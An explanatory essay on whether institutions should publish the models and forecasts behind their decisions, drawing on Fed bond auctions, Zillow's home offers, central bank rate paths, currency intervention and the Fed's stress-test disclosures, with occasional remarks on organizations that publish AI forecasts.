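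Suppose two bonds both trade at $100.00, but the Fed's model values bond A at $100.10 and bond B at $100.02. At equal prices, the Fed prefers A. A dealer who knows this can ask up to $100.08 for A and still match an offer of B at $100.00. Dealers could guess the Fed's preferences even if it didn't publish the model, because they could see the same market prices and fit similar models.

*Quantitative easing auctions of Treasury bonds* (Song and Zhu, 2018) uses records of these auctions that include the prices paid and the dealers' identities. It measures a bond's "cheapness", or how far its market price was below the value implied by a model of this kind. When cheapness was one standard deviation higher, the Fed bought $276 million more of the bond and paid an extra 2.6 cents per $100 of face value. The 2016 draft estimated the extra cost at 6.3 cents, so the size of the effect is less certain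 than its direction.

The total cost was small. In that draft, Song and Zhu estimate that the Fed paid between 0.71 and 2.73 cents per $100 more than the market's asking prices, or between $55 million and $213 million on $780 billion of purchases. They also conclude that the Fed gained by buying undervalued bonds. For example, if it paid $100.03 for a bond worth $100.10, it still gained, but less than if it had paid $100.00.

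The extra cost may have explanations other than dealers' knowledge of the model. A bond may be cheap because it is hard to trade, and a dealer would charge more to find a large amount of it even without knowing the Fed's model. Song and Zhu controlled for the standard factors that affect auction costs, but some trading difficulties may not show up in the data. Dealers also knew that the Fed would buy a great deal, which could have raised all their prices. That would help explain why the Fed paid more than market prices, but not why the markup was largest for the bonds its model favored. The 2016 draft also found that profits varied widely among dealers, which could reflect better guesses about the model, better access to bonds or both.

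An organization that ranks bids with AI could face the same problem. If the ranking depends mostly on public data, suppliers may learn which features the system favors and charge more for them. The Fed's losses were small partly because market prices limited what dealers could ask. A city buying custom software has no market price to compare with the vendor's offer, so a similar leak could cost it much more in percentage terms.

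### Why the Treasury announces its auctions

The US Treasury, which sells the government's bonds, wants buyers to know its plans. Frost (2024), in *Principles of U.S. Debt Management Policy*, lists being "regular and predictable" as one of three principles that guide the Treasury's borrowing. Garbade (2015), in *Treasury debt management under the rubric of regular and predictable issuance*, describes how officials followed this approach from 1983 to 2012, adjusting gradually as the government's needs changed. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, counted 444 Treasury auctions in fiscal year 2025, which raised $1.9 trillion in new money and refinanced $9.1 trillion of old debt.

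The Treasury announces its bond sales in advance to reduce investors' uncertainty. A pension fund that knows when the next 30-year bond is coming can set money aside for it, and a dealer can find customers early. If the Treasury sold bonds without warning, buyers would probably want a discount for the inconvenience. Lowering the interest rate on $1.9 trillion of borrowing by one hundredth of a percentage point saves $190 million a year.

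The Treasury's schedule lists when it will sell and how much, but not the lowest price it would accept. Investors all see the schedule at once, so they compete with one another. The Fed's model gave dealers a reason to charge more for particular bonds, while the Treasury's schedule helps them prepare to buy. Predictability may still cost the Treasury money, since traders can sell bonds before a large auction and buy them back afterward, much as they can trade ahead of pension funds' rebalancing.

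No experiment has measured how much the policy saves. In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury surprised investors by announcing that it would at least double some of its purchases of its own long-term bonds. Long-term interest rates fell at first but quickly rose again, according to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Many other things also move bond prices, so this shows little about the effect of surprises in general. Advisers whose slides the Treasury has published think that responding somewhat to market conditions could lower costs and still count as regular and predictable.

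### Zillow turns its estimate into an offer

Zillow, a US property website, has published computer estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006 and has used AI to produce them. In February 2021 it announced that the Zestimate would become its initial cash offer on eligible homes in more than 20 cities (Zillow, 2021). The program covered more than 500,000 properties (Claims Journal, 2021). If an owner accepted the published figure, Zillow inspected the home and, as KVIA reported, made an adjusted final offer. Zillow charged a fee of about 7.5% and planned to repair and resell the homes. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the buying business, blaming the difficulty of forecasting home prices, and it wrote down the value of its homes by more than $300 million.

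Zillow could lose money in two ways. The first was forecast error. If it bought a home for $400,000 and prices in the area fell by 3% before it could resell, it lost $12,000 regardless of what the owner knew. Keeping the forecast private would not have reduced that loss.

The second comes from owners' freedom to refuse an offer. Suppose Zillow offers its estimated price for each of 100 homes, all worth $400,000, and the estimate is $8,000 too high for half of them and $8,000 too low for the other half. If every owner accepts, the errors cancel out. But if 40 of the owners with high offers accept and only 10 of those with low offers do, Zillow overpays by an average of $4,800 on the 50 homes it buys, even though its estimates are right on average across all 100. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

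Owners could also choose when to accept. If the estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low each week, regardless of earlier weeks, an owner who watched it for four weeks would have a 94% chance of seeing it too high at least once. Real errors last longer than a week, so waiting would help less. But when a public estimate is also an offer, owners can still wait for a mistake in their favor, and Zillow has to find it before they do.

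The program had some protection against overpaying. The inspection could reveal a leaking roof, and Zillow offered the Zestimate only on homes where it had enough data. The fee could also absorb some overpayment, although it had to cover other costs. GeekWire reported a median error of 1.9%, but that was for homes already on the market, where the asking price helps the system. Estimates for other homes tend to be less accurate, so their owners have more chances to accept an offer that is too high.

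The closure doesn't show that publishing the estimate caused the losses. Zillow also bought homes through individual offers, and a change in the market would have hurt it whether or not it published the estimate. Researchers could help separate the two causes by comparing homes whose owners accepted the Zestimate with similar homes whose owners refused it and later sold to someone else. A general fall in prices would affect both groups, while adverse selection would produce larger overestimates among the homes Zillow bought.

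## What have central banks learned from publishing forecasts of their own interest rates?

A central bank usually wants people to study its forecasts, whereas Zillow had reason to worry about homeowners who studied its estimates. The bank's policy works partly by changing what people expect. The bank directly controls only the *policy rate*, a very short-term interest rate, while households and companies mostly borrow for longer. The rate on a two-year loan depends on what lenders expect the policy rate to average over those two years. Suppose the policy rate is 3% and everyone expects it to stay there, so a two-year loan costs about 3% plus the lender's margin. If the bank convinces lenders that it will raise the policy rate to 4% in a year, the two-year rate rises immediately to about 3.5% plus the margin.

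Traders who read a central bank's rate forecast partly serve the bank's goals, even though they trade for their own profit. The bank still worries that they may mistake the forecast for a promise, and that they may copy it instead of doing their own research, which would leave the bank with less to learn from market prices.

### How the banks make their paths

New Zealand's central bank began forecasting a 90-day interest rate, which closely follows its policy rate, in June 1997. Norway's began publishing a rate path in November 2005 and Sweden's in February 2007, according to Moessner and Nelson's *Central bank policy rate guidance and financial market functioning* (2008). All three banks work out which interest rates would bring inflation back to target, given their view of the economy, so the path changes when that view changes. Norway's bank also compares its rate with the one a simple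 formula would produce, so readers can see where its judgment differs from the formula.

The US Federal Reserve has published "dots" since January 2012. Four times a year, each of up to 19 policymakers names the interest rate they think would be appropriate at the end of the current year and of the next two or three years, and the Fed plots the answers anonymously on a chart. The median dot gets the most attention, but it is not quite a forecast of what the committee will do, because only 12 of the 19 vote at any meeting and nobody reconciles their answers. Each dot also depends on one person's view of the economy, and Witmer and Jain point out that readers therefore can't tell how any individual would respond to new conditions.

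Other banks reveal less. The central banks of England, Australia and the euro area base their economic forecasts on the interest rates that markets expect. If such a forecast shows inflation above target at the end of the period, a careful reader can infer that the bank probably thinks rates will need to be higher than markets expect. The central banks of Japan and Canada publish no interest rate path at all.

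### When people rely too much on a public forecast

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued that a public forecast can make people's decisions worse even if it contains real information and everyone interprets it correctly. In their model, each person has a private estimate of some unknown quantity, such as next year's interest rate, and everyone sees the same public forecast. Each person wants to be close to the truth but also close to what everyone else does. A bond trader might want both, for example, because traders can lose money by being right too early.

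The public forecast helps people both to be accurate and to match others, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. If w is the weight that accuracy alone would justify and r is how much people care about matching others, on a scale from 0 to 1, they give it a weight of w/(1 − r(1 − w)). In the model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only from accuracy.

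Suppose r is 0.75 and each trader's own estimate of next year's rate has a typical error of 0.50 percentage points. (The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error.)

| Typical error of the public forecast | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight traders give it | Typical error of traders' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | – | – | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 80% | 0.41 |
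| 1.00 | 20% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 2.00 | 6% | 20% | 0.57 |

A public forecast helps traders if it is as accurate as their own estimates, even though they rely on it too much. If its error is twice the error in their own estimates, they make worse decisions than they would without it.

Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, replied in 2006 that this model mostly supports publication. Economists measure a forecast's *precision* as one divided by its average squared error. In the model, publishing is better than silence whenever the ratio of the public forecast's precision to that of people's private estimates is more than 2r − 1. Since r is less than 1, 2r − 1 is also less than 1, so a public forecast at least as precise as the typical private estimate always helps. Svensson also showed that making an existing public forecast slightly more accurate can do harm only if the forecast is less than one-eighth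 as precise as private estimates, meaning its typical error is almost three times as large.

The disagreement is therefore about whether central banks know more about their future rates than traders do. A bank knows its own intentions, but its rate two years from now depends mostly on economic events that nobody can foresee. Witmer and Jain find that the Bank of Canada's staff forecasts help to predict rate changes only up to about six months ahead, which suggests that a bank's advantage is greatest for its next few decisions. They add that professional forecasters and markets have also struggled at longer horizons, so a central bank's distant forecasts may be poor but no worse than anyone else's.

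An organization that publishes an AI forecast of its next decision would probably pass Svensson's test, because its system can read internal documents that outsiders can't. Morris and Shin's problem arises only if many readers care about what the others do, so it doesn't apply to the city's software vendor, which doesn't need to match anybody. But landowners and builders might rely too heavily on a city's AI forecast of which district it will rezone, since each would rather invest where the others are investing.

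### How far markets follow the path

Moessner and Nelson tested whether the New Zealand central bank's interest rate forecasts moved market prices. They measured the surprise in each new forecast by comparing it with market prices from the day before and with the bank's forecast from the previous quarter. When a forecast for two to six quarters ahead was one percentage point higher than expected, the market's expected rate rose by 0.17 to 0.22 points that day. The rise may have been less than a full point partly because the surprise is hard to measure and partly because traders had good reasons to disagree with the bank.

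The study then looked for signs that traders had stopped paying attention to anything else. From August 2003 to December 2005, the Federal Reserve gave strong hints about its future rates. If traders had been relying on those hints, prices should have responded less to economic news, but they responded more to the monthly jobs report, probably because the Fed had named employment as an important factor in its decisions. The response to inflation news didn't change, and expected rates were no more volatile on days when the Fed or the European Central Bank announced decisions than on the days around them. The paper concludes that the risk of damaging markets is a weak argument against publishing rate forecasts.

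*How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, provides a more precise test. It covers dots published from September 2015 to June 2026 by the FOMC, the Fed's rate-setting committee. Before each release, the New York Fed asks market participants what they expect the median dot to be, so the researchers could measure the surprise directly. When the median was 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, market expectations rose by about 0.05 percentage points. The result was almost the same over the whole day as over the half hour around the release, before the chair's press conference could affect prices.

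A high dot could mean that the Fed expects a stronger economy or that it would respond more forcefully to the same economy. To separate the two, the researchers controlled for surprises in the Fed's growth and inflation forecasts. The effect of the dots barely changed, so traders seem to learn mainly about the Fed's decision rule from the dots.

They also estimated that after a surprise of 0.25 points in the dot for two years ahead, the market's forecast catches up over about six months, and the actual rate ends up about 0.18 points higher than people had expected before the release. Traders would have overshot by 0.07 points if they had taken the dot at face value, but they moved only 0.05 points and undershot by 0.13. These estimates are rough, with a range of plausible values about 0.4 points wide by the end of the two years.

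*Quantitative forward guidance through interest rate projections* (2022), a Bank for International Settlements study, found similar results for the central banks of New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Markets anticipated part of each change in a bank's published path and adjusted partly to the rest, but they did both to a lesser extent for more distant dates. The paths affected expectations even after the researchers accounted for the banks' economic forecasts.

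The evidence on whether publication makes private forecasters more accurate is mixed. In *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?* (2020), Monica Jain and Christopher Sutherland compared 23 countries and found that publishing a rate path reduced neither private forecasters' disagreement nor their errors. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that the dots improve U.S. forecasts on average but slow their response to news. The Fed updates the dots only once a quarter, and private forecasters keep giving the old ones too much weight after conditions change. This effect is clearer in surveys than in market prices, where people have money at stake.

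These studies suggest that traders initially react too little to new dots, while some forecasters later rely on old ones for too long. Only the second problem resembles the one Morris and Shin described, and more frequent updates might reduce that problem. A city could rerun its AI system every day at little cost, but readers could then match each change in the forecast to that day's news and learn how the city makes its decisions.

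### When the market was right and the bank was wrong

In September 2011, Sweden's policy rate was 2%, and its central bank, the Riksbank, published a path that rose over the next three years. Markets still expected the rate to fall. The Riksbank cut it that December, lowered it to 1% by the end of 2012 and reached zero in October 2014. Svensson, a deputy governor of the Riksbank from 2007 to 2013, analyzed the episode in *Forward Guidance* (2015). Because traders expected lower rates than the bank intended, longer-term rates were also lower, and borrowers faced an easier policy than the bank had announced.

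Svensson had a stake in the argument because he had voted for lower rates, but the later cuts are on record. The traders were clearly still using their own judgment. The path was still useful because it showed that the bank and the market disagreed, and a bank could treat such a gap as a warning to check its forecast.

US forecasts have missed badly too. In December 2018, the median dot for the end of 2021 was 3.1%. Money and Banking's *Dot-ology* gives the Fed's 70% range around that figure as 0.7% to 5.5%. After the pandemic began, the Fed cut the rate almost to zero and kept it there through the end of 2021, below even the bottom of that range. A reader who saw only the 3.1% would have had little idea how uncertain it was.

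### Does a published forecast bind the bank?

In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, Steil and Schuster (2026) argue that officials who publish a forecast of their own decisions are tempted to vote in line with it, even after new data undermine it. That would resemble the self-fulfilling forecasts discussed earlier, except that the forecaster is also the decision maker.

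Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, has offered some evidence that publishing forecasts affects when the Fed changes policy. He counted 39 important turning points in Fed policy since 2007, when the Fed began publishing its economic forecasts every quarter. About two-thirds came in the last few months of the year, compared with 32% over the previous two decades, according to 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026). Hilsenrath argues that because the "dots", officials' individual interest rate forecasts, refer to the end of the year, investors read them as promises by September and officials bunch their policy changes into the remaining months. In September 2025, for example, the median dot implied cuts totaling 0.75 points by December, including one made that day. A government shutdown then delayed much of the economic data, but the Fed made all the cuts anyway.

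The count is suggestive but far from conclusive. The dots did not exist until 2012, so they can't explain earlier turning points, and the financial crisis happened to peak in the autumn of 2008. The Fed might also have made the same cuts in 2025 with complete data. Still, Hilsenrath's remedy is easy to adopt. Each forecast would look exactly 12 months ahead, so that no single date attracts so much attention. An organization that publishes AI forecasts could do the same instead of always forecasting what it will do by the end of its budget year.

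The wording and timing of a forecast may matter as well. From December 2005 to August 2007, the European Central Bank used the phrase "strong vigilance" before each rate increase, and traders learned to treat it as an announcement of the increase. Otmar Issing, then the bank's chief economist, warned in 2005 that such code words create something close to a promise. Moessner and Nelson suggest that regular forecasts may look less like promises, because a bank that publishes on a fixed schedule isn't making a tactical choice each time it publishes.

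Sweden's experience is encouraging. In April 2022, the Riksbank published a scenario with higher inflation and showed how it might change its rate in response. By June inflation was close to that scenario, but the bank's new rate path differed from the one it had shown. Markets barely reacted, according to Witmer and Jain, perhaps because the bank had warned in April that its actual response might be different.

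### Why the Bank of Canada hesitates

The International Monetary Fund suggested in 2022 and 2023 that the Bank of Canada consider publishing a rate path. In a May 2026 paper, Witmer and Jain examine the options and are cautious about them. The Bank's Governing Council decides by consensus, and its members can agree on an economic forecast without agreeing on the rates that would produce it, so a rate path would be harder to negotiate than the forecast.

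The Bank could easily publish its staff's path instead, because the staff already produce one. But readers might mistake that path for the Council's view, and any difference between the two could distract from the reasons for the Council's choice. The staff's forecasts have also been persistently too high. The same objections apply to an AI system that advises a committee.

Witmer and Jain consider publishing only the average rate that the staff expect over the next two years. A rate of 3% for one year and 2% for the next has about the same effect on a two-year loan as 2.5% throughout, so the average would give borrowers most of the information they need without drawing attention to the timing of each change. This coarse disclosure wouldn't fix the accuracy problem, however, because the staff's two-year averages have also been far off.

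The paper also suggests publishing scenarios, such as how rates would change if wages and prices began pushing each other up, and an anonymous survey of the Bank's senior advisors. A survey could also create false confidence. If every advisor thinks 2.25% is the most likely rate after the next meeting, the chart would show complete agreement, even if each sees a 40% chance of a different rate. Asking for probabilities would help, though the advisors may not have a good basis for them. An AI system can easily supply probabilities, but they're useful only if someone has checked them against past decisions.

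The paper favors revealing more about what goes into the Council's decisions, such as simulations from the Bank's models, over publishing an interest rate path that claims to represent the Council's intentions. Outsiders could still make their own forecasts, and researchers already use AI agents to simulate the Fed's committee. The Fed also accidentally published its staff's projections in 2015.

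### The Fed reconsiders the dots

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, did not submit an interest-rate forecast, or "dot," at the committee's June meeting. The chart the Fed published on June 17 had 18 dots for 19 policymakers, Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*. The committee left rates unchanged and rewrote its statement to remove any hint about their future direction, in keeping with Warsh's promise to stop giving such guidance. By July, the communications review had grown into five task forces, on communications, the Fed's balance sheet, data, jobs and inflation (Pierson, 2026, *Fed launches task forces on data, jobs and inflation*).

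Supporters of the change point to the Fed's forecasting record. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the dots are probably more trouble than they are worth. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said in November that stating a rate path directly has limited value in normal times. She would rather help people understand how officials will respond to changes in the economy, so that investors can adjust their expectations as data arrive. The Chicago study partly supports her view, since traders seem to use the dots mainly to learn how the Fed responds. But the study can also support keeping the dots, because traders evidently learn something from them that they have not learned from the Fed's words.

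The review was still under way at the end of November 2026. The communications task force, whose members include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, was expected to give Warsh its recommendations soon. The Fed's revised calendar for 2027 no longer has the asterisks that marked the March, June and September meetings as the ones with new forecasts. This hints at a change but doesn't necessarily mean that the Fed will stop publishing dots. The calendar also reserves the October meeting for strategy, with no vote on rates, and moves the year's last rate decision from December to November, as Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first 'strategy-only' meeting* (2026) reported.

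No study has yet measured how Warsh's missing dot affected markets. After the June announcement, the S&P 500 index of US stocks fell 36 points, about half a percent, and gold fell $44, according to investingLive's *Markets shift in a hawkish direction after the FOMC statement* (2026). But traders were reacting to a new statement and 18 new dots at the same time. Leaving out one dot also has little effect on the median, which for 18 dots is the average of the middle two.

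Traders have so far anticipated the Fed's decisions without the chair's dot. Warsh withheld it again in September, when the Fed raised rates by a quarter point. Spivak (2026), in *The Fed Got a Lot More Hawkish*, notes that traders had fully expected the increase for days. By the end of November they also fully expected another quarter-point increase on December 9. This is weak evidence of what would happen without any dots, because traders could still see those of the other 18 officials. If the Fed drops the dot plot, researchers will be able to test whether its decisions surprise traders more often and whether prices respond more strongly to economic news.

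### Currency intervention, where traders are adversaries

Central banks are much more secretive about buying and selling currencies to influence exchange rates. Suppose a bank plans to buy $1 billion a day for ten days, and each day's purchase raises the dollar's price by 0.1%. If traders don't know the plan, the bank pays an average of 0.55% above the starting price, or $55 million extra in total. If they know it, they buy first, the price rises by 1% on the first day, and the bank pays $100 million extra. The traders gain the additional $45 million by knowing the plan.

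A bank that is buying dollars only to build up its reserves has lost $45 million. But if it wants a stronger dollar to help its exporters, it gets the full effect on the first day instead of the tenth, and may think that worth the $45 million.

A central bank that is trying to stop its currency from falling has more to hide. Suppose it is holding the exchange rate steady and will give up after spending $20 billion. Traders who know this can sell it $20 billion worth of the currency, wait for it to give up, and buy the currency back after it falls by 15%, making $3 billion. The $20 billion works like a limit price, and a forecast that revealed it would show traders exactly how much they needed to sell.

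Utpal Bhattacharya and Paul Weller modeled this kind of conflict in *The advantage to hiding one's hand* (1997). In their model, only the bank knows its exchange-rate target, while speculators have private information about where the rate is heading. Each side tries to learn from the other's trades. The paper identifies conditions under which the bank does better by keeping its target and the size of its trades secret. Japan's government often keeps such details secret. In spring 2024 it spent about ¥9.8 trillion buying yen and confirmed the total only at the end of May.

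But the evidence doesn't always favor secrecy. In *When Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?* (2019), Marcel Fratzscher and colleagues used daily data from 33 countries between 1995 and 2011 and found that large interventions could move flexible exchange rates if the central bank made them public. In August 2013, Brazil's central bank announced that it would offer, by the end of the year, $60 billion of protection against a fall in its currency, the real. In *FX interventions in Brazil* (2017), Marcos Chamon, Márcio Garcia and Laura Souza compared the real with a mix of other countries' currencies and estimated that the program made it more than 10% stronger. A second program, announced that December, had a smaller effect that they could not distinguish from chance.

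Banks may announce mainly the programs they expect to succeed, which would make publicity look more effective than it is. These banks' announcements were also closer to commitments than forecasts. Brazil stated how much it would offer and when, so traders who bet against the real knew how much intervention to expect.

The Swiss National Bank would have found it harder to publish a forecast of its decisions about the franc. In September 2011, it announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency if necessary. On January 12, 2015, its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said publicly that the minimum rate must remain the cornerstone of its policy. Three days later the bank abandoned the minimum rate, and the franc rose by well over 10% against the euro.

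If the bank had instead published an honest forecast on January 12 of a 50% chance that it would end the policy that week, everyone holding euros would have had a reason to exchange them for francs immediately. The bank would have had to buy huge amounts of euros or end the policy at once, so the forecast would probably have pushed the true chance close to 100%. Only forecasts close to 0% or 100% could have stayed accurate, so the bank had no way to admit publicly that it was undecided.

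An AI system advising the bank could have produced the 50% figure instead of its staff, and releasing the figure would have been just as dangerous. Few organizations face thousands of traders who can act within seconds, but some have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If an employer publishes an AI forecast that it has a 50% chance of giving in to strikers this week, the strikers have a good reason to hold out for another week.

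## What happens when a regulator publishes the model behind its decisions?

A rate path shows traders what a central bank expects to do. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve revealed more by publishing the models it uses to work out how much capital each large US bank must hold. *Capital* is, roughly, the owners' money in a bank. A bank that has $1 trillion in loans and other assets and owes $900 billion to depositors and lenders has $100 billion of capital, so it can lose that much and still repay them. Owners tend to prefer less capital because that raises the return on each dollar they put in, but regulators want more because a bank's failure also hurts other people.

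The Fed's yearly stress test uses the models to forecast each bank's income and losses in an imaginary recession, with unemployment reaching at least 10%. This forecast began to set banks' capital requirements in 2020, as Fed governor Michael Barr explained in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). The Fed takes the projected fall in the bank's *capital ratio*, which is its capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. It then adds a year of planned dividends. The total, or 2.5% if that is higher, is the bank's *stress capital buffer*, which it must hold on top of a basic minimum. If the models show a ratio falling from 12% to 9.5%, and dividends would take another 0.5%, the buffer is 3%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $30 billion.

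The models forecast a bank's losses, and the Fed's decision follows from those losses by simple arithmetic. Anyone with the models and the bank's data can therefore work out the decision.

### What a bank can do with the models

With the complete models, a bank can enter its own loans, see its requirement, change the loans and try again. Suppose the published model projects losses of 8% on office loans and 3% on warehouse loans. A bank's own analysts expect its office loans to lose only 6%, and they know of some high-interest warehouse loans that would probably lose 7%. If the bank moves $10 billion from the office loans to those warehouse loans, the model's projected losses fall by $500 million, which lowers the bank's requirement, but the losses the bank itself expects rise by $100 million.

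This can work even if the model is unbiased. Its errors may cancel out across the whole market, but the bank can choose the loans on which the model is too optimistic, much as homeowners could accept only the Zillow offers that were too high.

Barr describes how some banks in the late 2010s bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, since renewing them would have become extremely expensive once a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The banks needed only a rough idea of the scenario to use these hedges, not the full models.

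### What secrecy does to a cautious bank

Banks have long complained that they can prepare carefully for a stress test and still fail it unexpectedly. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) weigh that complaint against the risk that banks will game the test. In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It prefers the risky asset even when it is bad for the public, because other people bear part of the damage in a crisis. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only its model's rough estimate. If the estimate is below a passing mark, the bank has to switch to the safe asset and also suffers a loss, such as a fall in its share price.

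In a small example, banks are considering 30 loan portfolios: ten weak, ten sound and ten strong. Each weak portfolio that goes ahead costs the public $10 million on average, while each sound one gains it $5 million and each strong one $6 million. The regulator can't tell which is which, but its model gives every portfolio a score.

| | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak portfolios | 6 | 3 | 1 |
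| Sound portfolios | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Strong portfolios | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A hard test passes only portfolios with high scores, while an easy test also passes those with medium scores. Suppose a bank earns as much from a portfolio that passes as it loses from one that fails. If the bank can't see a portfolio's score, it will go ahead with it only when the chance of passing is at least half.

| Policy | Weak portfolios that go ahead | Sound | Strong | Gain to the public |
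|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, model published | 1 | 3 | 6 | $41 million |
| Hard test, model secret | 0 | 0 | 6 | $36 million |
| Easy test, model published | 4 | 7 | 9 | $49 million |
| Easy test, model secret | 0 | 7 | 9 | $89 million |

When the model is public, banks go ahead with any portfolio that will pass, including weak ones the model has misjudged. When the model is secret and the test is hard, banks drop the sound portfolios along with the weak ones, because even the sound ones have only a 30% chance of passing. The public is then worse off than if the model were public. If the regulator makes the test easier, sound portfolios have a 70% chance of passing and weak ones only 40%, so banks submit the sound ones and still drop the weak. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can choose the passing mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

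The regulator has to be willing to make decisions it will regret. Under the easy secret test, it rejects three sound portfolios and one strong one, even though it could infer that every portfolio submitted is useful because banks have already dropped the weak ones. If it approved them all, banks would start submitting weak portfolios again.

Secrecy works less well when failing costs a bank little. If failure costs only 60% of what a pass earns, banks will submit any portfolio with at least a 37.5% chance of passing, so they submit the weak ones even under the easy secret test. The public's gain falls to $49 million, the same as with a published model. Suppose the regulator instead tells each bank only whether its score is high. Banks with high scores submit everything, including one weak portfolio. A bank with a weak portfolio and no high score has only a one-in-three chance of passing,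 so it doesn't submit. The public's gain rises to $79 million.

This is a *cutoff rule*, a form of coarse disclosure that reveals only whether the score is above some level. Leitner and Williams show that cutoff rules are the best of the rules that group neighboring scores together. Other rules can do better, such as one in an earlier draft (Leitner and Williams 2020) that gives the same message for very low and very high scores. That message would discourage only banks with weak loans, because they would read it as bad news while banks with strong loans would read it as good news.

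Full disclosure can work better than secrecy if banks differ a great deal and the regulator must give them all the same test. Suppose one bank won't act unless it is 95% sure of passing, another needs only a 20% chance, and each is considering 30 portfolios like those above. If the model is secret, the first bank never goes ahead under either test, and the public gains at most $51 million from the second. If the regulator publishes an easy test, the public gains $49 million from each bank.

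In this theory a bank either passes or fails the test, but the US test no longer works that way. A bank that guesses wrong about the Fed's models now gets a somewhat higher buffer, which is less frightening than failing. Secrecy therefore probably encourages less caution, and discourages less useful lending, in reality than in the theory. There is some evidence for the effect on lending. Leitner and Williams cite work by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that banks cut back on mortgage lending while they were unsure how a new US mortgage rule would treat it.

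The 2020 draft also considers what happens when the regulator's model becomes more accurate, as it might with AI. Banks then find it harder to pass with weak portfolios, which strengthens the case for secrecy, but the regulator also depends less on what banks know, which strengthens the case for publishing. The overall effect could favor either one.

### The Fed opens its models

In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise its stress tests, and several bank trade associations sued it that month. They argued that the Fed should propose its models and scenarios for public comment because the test results set a legal requirement. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to pause the case, and the Fed committed to disclosing its models, according to Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

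The Fed's board voted 6 to 1 for the proposal on October 24, 2025, with Barr opposed. It would require the Fed to publish its models and scenarios every year, ask for comments on any important change to the models, and base the test on what banks hold on September 30 instead of December 31 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). The Fed posted comprehensive documentation of the models on its website along with the proposal, without waiting for comments (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025).

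The proposal combined three separate changes: publishing the Fed's models, giving the public a regular say in them, and altering the models themselves. Barr objects to all three in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025).

Barr's most quoted figure, $115 billion, concerns the third change. If the Fed had used its new models of credit, trading and operational losses in the 2024 or 2025 test, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion across the banks. The figure compares two sets of models applied to the same banks, so it includes no gaming. According to the proposal, a change to the model that forecasts banks' revenue before loan losses would largely offset the difference. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new revenue model relies on banks' own estimates, which banks will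 have a reason to make more optimistic.

If the Fed publishes its models, Barr expects banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to adjust their balance sheets temporarily so that they look safer in the test. He also expects many banks to buy the same favored assets, which would make them all vulnerable to the same shock. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much capital requirements would fall as a result. He adds that the Fed can't undo the disclosure if it proves to be a mistake.

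Barr also worries that public comment will slow the models' development and push them in one direction, since banks will object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about whatever lowers them. He points to the stress test that a federal regulator used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator had not updated its estimates as the mortgage market changed, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Because the test failed mainly from being out of date, it is good evidence for Barr's concern about slow updating but much weaker evidence about gaming.

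Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, takes the opposite view. She said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. In Senate testimony, Bowman (2026) argued that the changes would fix shortcomings in the models and make requirements less volatile. She also expects comments to expose errors the Fed has missed. An official quoted by GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, says examiners can guard against gaming by watching for changes in banks' portfolios. Examiners did eventually catch the macro hedges, but a subtler shift toward loans whose risk the model misestimates would be harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

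Much of the disagreement is about spare capital. Large banks complained that they held more capital than they needed because they couldn't predict the result of the earlier version of the test. Barr agrees that banks will hold less capital once the test becomes more predictable, but he thinks this will leave them weaker in a crisis.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first correct the models in light of the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented again, saying that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). The freeze also makes the 2026 test little use as evidence about gaming, because banks could not lower their buffers by doing well in it.

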